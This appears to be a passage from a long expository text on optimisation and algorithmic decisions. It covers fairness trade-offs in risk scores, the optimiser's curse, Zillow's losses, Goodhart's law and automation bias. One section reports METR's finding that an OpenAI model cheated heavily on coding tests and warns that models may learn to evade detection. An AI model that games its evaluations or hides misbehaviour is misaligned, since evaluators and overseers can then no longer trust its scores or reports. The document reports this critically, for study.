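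Chouldechova used records on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raised the ratio further.

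Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let a be the average score of people who will reoffend and b the average score of those who will not. In a calibrated system, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

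p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

which gives p × (1 − a) = (1 − p) × b. If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless a is 1 and b is 0, when the equation holds for any p.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these results apply to any way of producing scores, including human judgment. A court that replaced COMPAS with unaided judges would face the same conflict, though it would be harder to see.

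The conflict may also be small. If the base rates in the table were 0.21 and 0.20 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the false positive rates would be about 0.080 and 0.075. Better prediction reduces the conflict too. If PPV were 0.9 and FNR 0.1, base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 would give false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.025. The first would still be four times the second, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5.

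Another reply is that base rates come from arrest records, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% is measurement error. This is a serious objection to treating the recorded rates as facts about crime, but the mathematical conflict remains wherever the true rates differ.

The most useful response is to ask what the score is for. Calibration matters to a judge because, if a score of 0.4 meant different risks in different groups, she would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. False positive rates matter more to defendants who would not reoffend but could be jailed because of a high score. When a high score brings extra help, as in the care-management programme, the main harm is missing people who need it. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social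 and ethical concept, so although an equation can show which conditions conflict, people have to choose between them.

### Whose values, and which ones?

Somebody also has to decide how much each aim counts. Suppose a hospital gives a weight of w to health need and 1 − w to expected cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One patient scores 0.9 for need and 0.3 for cost, and another 0.5 and 0.8. The first ranks higher when

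0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

which is true when w is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56. An engineer who sets w at 0.5 because it looks neutral has chosen the second patient.

Asking people what they want does not always give a usable weight. A patient may be unable to rank a longer life on dialysis against a shorter one without it. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, an extra week of life on dialysis would make her choose dialysis, and it may not. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. No single utility scale can represent them, because it must either rank one option higher or rank the two equally.

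Critics object that incomplete preferences can lead a person to a bad result. She might swap option A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, without thinking either swap is a mistake at the time. But she can avoid this without inventing a ranking of A and B, as long as she never accepts an option that is worse than one she has already given up.

Preferences also change. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), a man might rate life without a leg at 0.4 before losing it and at 0.7 a year afterwards. If the treatment that could save his leg has an expected utility of 0.5, it is better than amputation by his earlier rating but worse by his later one. More data might help doctors predict the change, but would not settle which rating they should use.

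A public body has the further problem of combining the preferences of many people. Suppose three managers rank a hospital's options for next year's budget:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Nurses | Scanner | Beds |
| Manager 2 | Scanner | Beds | Nurses |
| Manager 3 | Beds | Nurses | Scanner |

Two of the three managers prefer nurses to a scanner, two prefer a scanner to beds, and two prefer beds to nurses. Each has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no group ranking for an optimiser to follow.

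The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
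- No one person's preferences always prevail.

A points system, for example, breaks the third condition. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. If three people rank A first, B second and C third, and two people rank B first, C second and A third, then B beats A by seven points to six. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

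Groups can still make reasonable decisions despite Arrow's theorem. If the options lie on a line, such as the size of a budget, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting by an odd number of people selects the middle person's ideal. Groups can also use scores that show how strongly people feel, which Arrow's framework excludes. They then have to assume that one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, and people may exaggerate. A public body's choice of method is a value judgment that computation can't make for it.

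### Is there always something to maximise?

Recht argues in his book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) that optimisation works only when people can clearly define and measure a goal that will not keep changing, and when those affected agree that a mathematical answer is good enough. Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book, summarises the argument as saying that people sometimes cannot optimise a decision because they cannot settle on a single goal or put a number on it. A machine-learning researcher's response to the book, *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026), adds that people in the field often fool themselves by inventing a flawed proxy and declaring it the perfect objective.

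In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in having to state the objective. A manager may not know why she hired one salesperson over another, but if a company trains a model to find the applicants who will bring in the most revenue, a court can ask whether revenue was a reasonable objective. If admitting more minority students would lower a college's average first-year grades, an algorithm can estimate by how much, and the college then has to say what trade-off it accepts. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this works only if organisations keep their data and design records and let others examine them. Without rules requiring this, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

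The care-management study shows both the benefit and the limits of an explicit target. Researchers traced the algorithm's bias to its target, and the manufacturer found that a different target removed most of it. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have taken much longer. But the original target was already known. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. An explicit target can be criticized, but here the experts judged the algorithms by the same proxy. Stating a target also doesn't reveal what it omits. For example, the price of the cheapest diet didn't show that people would hate eating it.

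An explicit target is well justified when an institution makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. A hospital with 100 places will favour some patients over others whether or not it writes down a formula, and a written formula is easier to challenge. Recht's argument is stronger when a patient is choosing how to spend her last months, or a town is deciding whether to close a school. If the people involved are still working out what they want, a precise weight would describe a trade-off none of them has made.

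## What optimisation does to an imperfect target

Once an organisation has set a target, it can use a computer to find the option that scores highest against it. An option may score highest because it is good or because its score overstates how good it is. The more options the computer compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is much too high. Errors that would hardly matter in a typical option can therefore determine which option the computer selects.

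### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company is choosing among ten projects, each of which is really worth 100. Its analysts' estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 115. If the company picks the project with that estimate, it will on average expect about 115 but get 100.

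Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The analysts are not biased, but the company acts only on the highest estimate, which is too high on average. The overestimate grows with the number of options.

| Number of equally good options | Average of the highest estimate | Real value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 108 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
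| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |

The company's choice among these projects is not a mistake, because no other would have been better. But if the chosen project costs 110, the company should not have bought it.

The chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

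The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected value = m + k × (estimate − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true value of such options, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the estimate. The ten projects have identical true values, so τ and k are both 0 and the corrected value is 100. If true values had a standard deviation of 10, as the errors do, k would be 0.5 and an estimate of 115 would become 107.5.

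When all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage changes the value the company expects but not which option ranks highest. When some estimates are more reliable than others, it can also change the ranking. Suppose that m is 100 and τ is 10. Project A has an estimate of 115 with an error of 10, and project B has an estimate of 112 with an error of 5. For A, k is 100/200 = 0.5, so its corrected value is 107.5. For B, k is 100/125 = 0.8, so its corrected value is 109.6, and the company should choose B.

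The correction requires knowing m, τ and σ. A company that runs hundreds of similar projects can estimate them from its own records. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd and colleagues do this for large collections of experiments, using a model that can shrink some results more than others. They report that the model reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta. A company facing a new kind of decision has to guess these numbers, and if it sets τ too low, it will dismiss a project that really is exceptional.

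Another remedy is to estimate the winning project's value again using new data. The new estimate will average 100, because the company did not use it to choose the project.

### Why Zillow stopped buying houses

For three and a half years the American property company Zillow ran a business that used automated valuations to make quick cash offers for houses, then resold the houses it bought. In November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had reduced the book value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for.

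Zillow said house prices had proved too unpredictable. On a call with investors, its managers said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that they had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead it earned a margin of almost 6% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Its forecasts had lagged behind soaring prices early in the year. Zillow sped up its purchases, and then price growth slowed.

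Economists have offered a different explanation, adverse selection, which depends on who accepts an offer. Suppose 200 houses look identical to the algorithm, which values each at $300,000. Half are really worth $320,000, and half are worth $280,000 because of faults that only their owners know about. The valuation is right on average, but if 10 owners of the better houses accept because they are in a hurry, and 40 owners of the worse ones accept, the company buys 50 houses worth an average of $288,000 and overpays by an average of $12,000 each. Adverse selection resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers pick out the company's overestimates.

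Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, used data from 2013 to 2018 to study companies of this kind. They found that the companies earned about 5% between buying and selling, so they could not afford large errors and avoided houses that were hard to value from recorded features. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer must rely on the seller's description.

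A revision of the paper by Buchak and colleagues applies the argument to Zillow. In June 2021 the typical house found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Owners of good houses then had little reason to accept a discount for a fast sale. In the paper's simulation of such a market, about 80% of the houses the company bought after judging them sound had hidden faults.

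Selection alone cannot easily explain the swing from profit to loss, because the market was already moving very fast in the second quarter, when Zillow made money. Rising prices may have hidden the cost of bad purchases until price growth slowed. Zillow's explanation is also incomplete, since its competitors faced the same market and appear to have cut back their buying in late 2021.

The two explanations fit together, because a company that misjudges prices will buy more houses when its offers are too high. Suppose its offers are 5% too high in one quarter, when 15 of 100 owners accept, and 5% too low in the next, when 5 of 100 accept. Its errors cancel out across all its offers, but it overpays by 2.5% on average for the houses it buys. Zillow said only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, so its average error on the houses it bought could differ greatly from its average error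 across all offers.

People also overrode the algorithm, according to the economist Amit Seru, a co-author of the study. He told Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, that to compete, Zillow had bid more for ordinary houses than its own model predicted they were worth. If so, part of the loss came from the managers' strategy rather than the valuations. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively, and their data end before that expansion.

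### Goodhart's law and its causes

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary policy that others later generalised into Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law concerns measures that work reasonably well until someone tries to maximise them, unlike the health-cost score for care programmes, which was a poor measure of need from the start. In a 2018 paper, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways maximising a measure can spoil it, and schools provide an example of each.

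**Noise** in a measure leads to the optimiser's curse again when we select the highest scorer. The school with the best test results in a region was probably lucky as well as good, so its results will probably be less impressive next year.

A relationship that holds over the usual range can break down or reverse outside it. For example, pupils who do an hour of homework a night may learn more than pupils who do none, but that doesn't mean pupils who do six hours learn the most.

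**Causal confusion.** Children with many books at home may read better mainly because their parents enjoy reading with them. A school that sends every family a box of books will raise the number of books at home but may not improve anyone's reading.

Teachers whose pay depends on test scores can game the target by drilling pupils on likely questions or discouraging weak pupils from taking the test. Scores then rise without a matching gain in learning, and a model retrained on those scores will learn from the changed behaviour.

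Shrinkage corrects only for noise. A larger sample also reduces noise, but in the other cases it gives a more precise estimate of something that no longer tracks the goal. A school can detect a harmful extreme by increasing homework in small steps and checking what pupils learn. It can test whether the books help by giving them to randomly chosen families. Gaming is harder to deal with because people can adapt to each new measure.

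### When an objective leaves something out

Even without noise or gaming, a measure can fail because it covers only some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine optimises an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete for them.

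They first prove that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows how the four attributes change from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, assuming that none can fall below zero.

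| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system's score rises throughout. Overall value rises at first, because revenue and engagement were low and worth increasing, but then falls below its starting level. A designer who tested the system only early on would conclude that the objective worked.

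In this example the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem states when the damage has no limit. Whatever level of value the person names, optimisation will eventually push the outcome below it if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both possible and acceptable to the person form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
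- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The first condition often holds because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in revenue is worth less and requires giving up more of everything else. Under these conditions, the result applies to any incomplete objective that rewards increases in the attributes it includes, so adding an attribute doesn't help unless it completes the list.

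The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the machine optimises it as far as possible. An algorithm that ranks 500 patients for a care programme can do only limited damage, because it has to choose among those patients and cannot alter them to raise its score. A system that adjusts what millions of people see every day has much more freedom, so the theorem is more relevant to it.

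### When a proxy stays safe

Goodhart's law is too pessimistic if it means that maximising a measure always fails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal. It examines what happens to G among options whose measure exceeds a threshold m, as m rises.

| Form of the law | What happens as the threshold rises |
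|---|---|
| None | The measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If G and ξ follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, and G varies more than ξ, the law is benign. For a high threshold, the average of G is roughly

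(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. With a = 100, b = 25 and c = 0, the fraction is 0.8, so selecting options above a high threshold yields about 80% of the apparent benefit. When c is zero, this fraction is the shrinkage factor k. A university that admits only applicants with extremely high test scores is in this position. The scores no longer distinguish much among the people it admits, but on average those people are still better than applicants with lower scores.

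Without the condition that the goal varies more, the fraction can be negative. Suppose that a = 25, b = 100 and c = −40, which could happen if the weakest schools inflate their scores the most. The fraction is then −15/45, or −1/3, so schools with higher scores are worse on average.

The outcome also depends on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare if errors follow a normal distribution, which has light tails, and more common if the distribution has heavy tails. Suppose a hospital ranks 10,000 patients by a blood test, and misplaced decimal points have made ten results so high that those patients top the ranking. They make up only 1% of the group if the hospital selects the top 1,000 patients, but the whole group if it selects the top ten.

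Earlier work had shown that the weak form applies when the goal has light tails and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the two are dependent, with large discrepancies tending to occur where the goal is low. The strong form then applies, so stricter selection leads to worse results. In their example, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so predicting the effect of selection requires knowing how the discrepancy relates to the goal as well as how heavy its tail is.

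These results describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, so a hospital cannot use them to decide where to stop raising it. The conditions are also hard to check because the cases that matter most are the rarest in the data. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in real applications.

### AI systems that exploit their scores

Like people, AI systems that carry out long tasks can find ways to get a high score without doing the work. This has become a serious problem for those who test them.

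METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies to improve a result, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

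| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same test, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting it as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have been able to complete honestly.

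METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It avoided a false conclusion only because its staff looked for cheating and had this other evidence. A buyer who saw only an automated score could easily have believed the highest figure.

The evidence has limits. METR notes that the rate of cheating can change with the wording of the instructions. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. And the test involved programming tasks, where a model can take many steps and affect its own score, while a fixed formula that predicts whether a defendant will appear in court can do neither.

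### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to optimise less. Suppose one of 10,000 options would be disastrous but has the highest score. A computer that picks the top option will pick the disaster. One that picks at random from the 1,000 best-scoring options has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, though over thousands of such decisions it will probably pick the disaster at least once. Picking at random also sacrifices gains when the score is accurate. If the scores are normally distributed, the top option is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 1,000 average about 1.75, so an organisation with an accurate score would give up more than half of the possible gain.

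AI developers can also limit optimisation by penalising a system for departing from its previous behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this can fail when the reward has heavy tails. Some behaviour will then earn an arbitrarily high score and only a small penalty, while achieving little of the real goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other limits. One requires the machine to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the content example, this rule would have blocked all progress, because revenue and engagement could rise only if diversity and well-being fell. The rule also requires someone to identify what the objective omits.

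Their alternative is to let people revise the objective as conditions change. The objective should include the attributes that are currently worth most for the resources they use. In the content example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worthwhile, and the designers should stop the system. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not prevent them from changing its objective. Combining the two limits leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but people would still have to know how much they value each attribute at every stage.

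An organisation can also admit that it is unsure of the objective. In the earlier example of two patients, the needier patient ranked first if the weight on need was above about 0.56. If the hospital's managers agree only that the weight should be between 0.5 and 0.7, the program should refer this pair to a person. It can decide automatically when the same patient ranks first at every weight in the range. This avoids false precision about the weights, but it cannot protect anything missing from every version of the objective.

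Using several measures helps most against noise. If the company with ten projects had four independent estimates of each, averaging them would halve the standard deviation of the errors to 5, and the best-looking project would seem to be worth about 108 instead of 115. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining measures could make them more robust but leave this for future work. The benefit disappears if all the measures share a fault, as four tests would if drilling raised scores on all four. Setting a minimum for each measure gives more protection than averaging because a very high score on one cannot make up for a collapse in another.

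All these remedies require some knowledge of how the score differs from the goal, which an audit of outcomes can provide. The organisation takes a random sample of the options it chose and directly measures what it cares about, even if measuring every case would be too expensive. It has to sample from its choices because a score can be right on average for all options and still be wrong for the chosen ones. If a company bought several thousand houses with the same mix of sound and faulty ones as in the earlier example, it could check the resale prices of a random 100 and estimate its average overpayment of $12,000 with a standard error of only about $1,600.

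Audits can come too late, however. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. It was buying houses much faster than it could learn from resales whether its earlier purchases had been sound. A company in this position can limit its purchases until enough houses have sold, but it will lose business to less careful competitors.

An audit can also become a target. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported its model's misbehaviour, but warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. A hospital that pays managers according to audit results runs the same risk. Keeping some checks out of training and pay decisions reduces the pressure to game them, but the organisation must still act on what those checks find without making them targets too.

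## How people come to over-rely on automated advice

Many organisations expect a person to catch the errors that their audits miss. For example, a radiologist and the software may both read a scan, and a teacher can change a mark proposed by a grading program. This works only if the person notices that the advice is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people often follow wrong advice, but also often ignore good advice.

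### The four outcomes of advice

A person can follow or override advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a program advises a doctor on whether to call back each of 1,000 patients, and its advice is right for 900 of them. Because the only options are to call a patient back or not, overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides the advice |
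|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900 patients) | 720 right decisions | 180 wrong decisions (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong (100 patients) | 60 wrong decisions (over-reliance) | 40 right decisions |

The doctor makes the right decision for 760 patients, while the program alone would be right for 900. She corrects 40 of its errors but adds 180 of her own. As with Meehl's broken leg, her overrides help only if more of them are right than wrong. If she overrode only 5% of the correct advice, or 45 cases, she would still have to catch more than 45 of the program's 100 errors to improve on it.

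Over-reliance is not always a mistake. If a program has an excellent record and a doctor has no sign that it is wrong this time, following it can be a sound choice that turns out badly.

The table also doesn't show what the doctor would have done without the program. She might have got some of the 60 cases wrong anyway. Researchers can't tell how much harm wrong advice does unless they know how people decide the same cases unaided, and several of the best-known studies did not measure this.

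Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem, such as a tumour, because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a false alarm or a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it.

### An experiment in a flight simulator

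In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in 80 students who monitored instruments and responded to events in a simulated flight. Half the students had only the instruments. The others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always accurate.

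When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is better evidence that the computer caused errors, because both groups faced the same events. The second has no comparison group, since students without the computer could not receive a wrong recommendation.

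The computer was also useful. A NASA report on the research, *Automation*, states that it modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the aid works, l the loss when it fails, and f the share of cases in which it fails. The aid helps if (1 − f) × g is greater than f × l, which means that

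f < g / (g + l)

If an aid raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 38 when it fails, it improves average accuracy only if it fails in fewer than about 12% of cases. If its failures are also more serious than the errors it prevents, it must fail even less often to be worth using.

The participants were students in a basic simulator and had much less at stake than a crew, but Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. Mosier's later research found omission errors among professional pilots too, and the more experienced pilots were more likely to make them.

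### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give attention the central role in explaining these errors, rather than laziness or excessive trust. They reviewed earlier studies and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when they are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

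A nurse might look after several patients while software monitors their vital signs. At first, she often checks the software's readings against the patients. They are nearly always right, so she begins to spend that time on work that nobody else will do. If the software then misses something, she is less likely to notice, and if she doesn't notice, she has no reason to start checking again. If the software errs once in 500 cases and she handles ten a day, she will encounter an error only about once every 50 working days.

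Some people check the data that contradict a recommendation but don't take in what they have seen, perhaps because they already expect the data to agree. Parasuraman and Manzey found poor monitoring and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions alone do not prevent either problem.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, the habit of not monitoring the system closely. The difference matters to designers because wrong advice at least draws attention to a case, while missing advice gives the person no prompt to look.

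### Doctors who had learned about AI's errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether knowing how language models fail protects doctors from following the models' errors. The study took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

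Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received recommendations without errors. Three doctors scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

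| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the second group's cases had no planted errors, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages.

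The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice. It therefore shows that errors in the recommendations lowered the doctors' scores, but not that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A tool with clinically significant errors in half of its cases would be unusually bad, so the average loss in ordinary use could be much smaller.

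### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

People also follow wrong advice from other people, so some over-reliance on AI may have little to do with automation. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. To isolate the effect of automation, they changed only the stated source of the mark, telling some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

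The mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. In the "harsh" version, four of the five answers were correct and the pupil deserved 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was correct and the pupil deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out the right mark. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the right one.

| Proposed mark | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label |
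|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

On average, teachers corrected about 54% of the harsh error when they believed a colleague had made it, and about 47% when it was labelled as AI. The paper's headline figure estimates that the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, the effect is small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under both labels.

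For lenient marks, the researchers found no clear difference between the labels. But the confidence interval for the AI effect was wide (−0.63 to 0.41), so this half of the experiment is weak evidence that the label makes no difference.

The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlapped with those for other teachers, so the results don't establish that older staff make safer reviewers.

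It is less clear why the label mattered. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people interpret strictness in an AI system as competence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to the system's perceived ability. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, and the researchers describe this part of the evidence as only suggestive.

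The task was deliberately easy, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers marking real work might take more care, or might be too tired to check. No group marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark, so the experiment measures the extra effect of the AI label, not the full effect of receiving advice.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

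*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same people read mammograms with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

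On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors by experienced specialists, who had found most of these cancers on their own. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. That fits a less thorough search, but such a small change can hardly explain the whole drop.

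Despite the AI's false alarms, the readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the 14 healthy cases with it, compared with 21% without it. The system gave each marked area a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and displayed anything scoring 10 or more, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's scan that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, which marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

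The study was small and used one company's system. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had limited experience with AI. Every reader worked without AI first, so some of the measured effect of AI may come from reading the cases a second time.

The 32-point drop also applies only to cancers that the system missed. Suppose that it misses 100 of 1,000 cancers in ordinary screening. Readers using the system would find 39 of those 100 instead of 71, a loss of 32. They would make up for this if the system helped them find 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of about 3.6 percentage points. To decide whether the system saves lives, a screening programme needs to know both the loss among cancers the system misses and the gain among the rest.

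In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses, but AI assistance still raised their overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.90. They would probably have missed some of the same findings without the AI.

An earlier experiment had even more striking results than the NHS study. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but the wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

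| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

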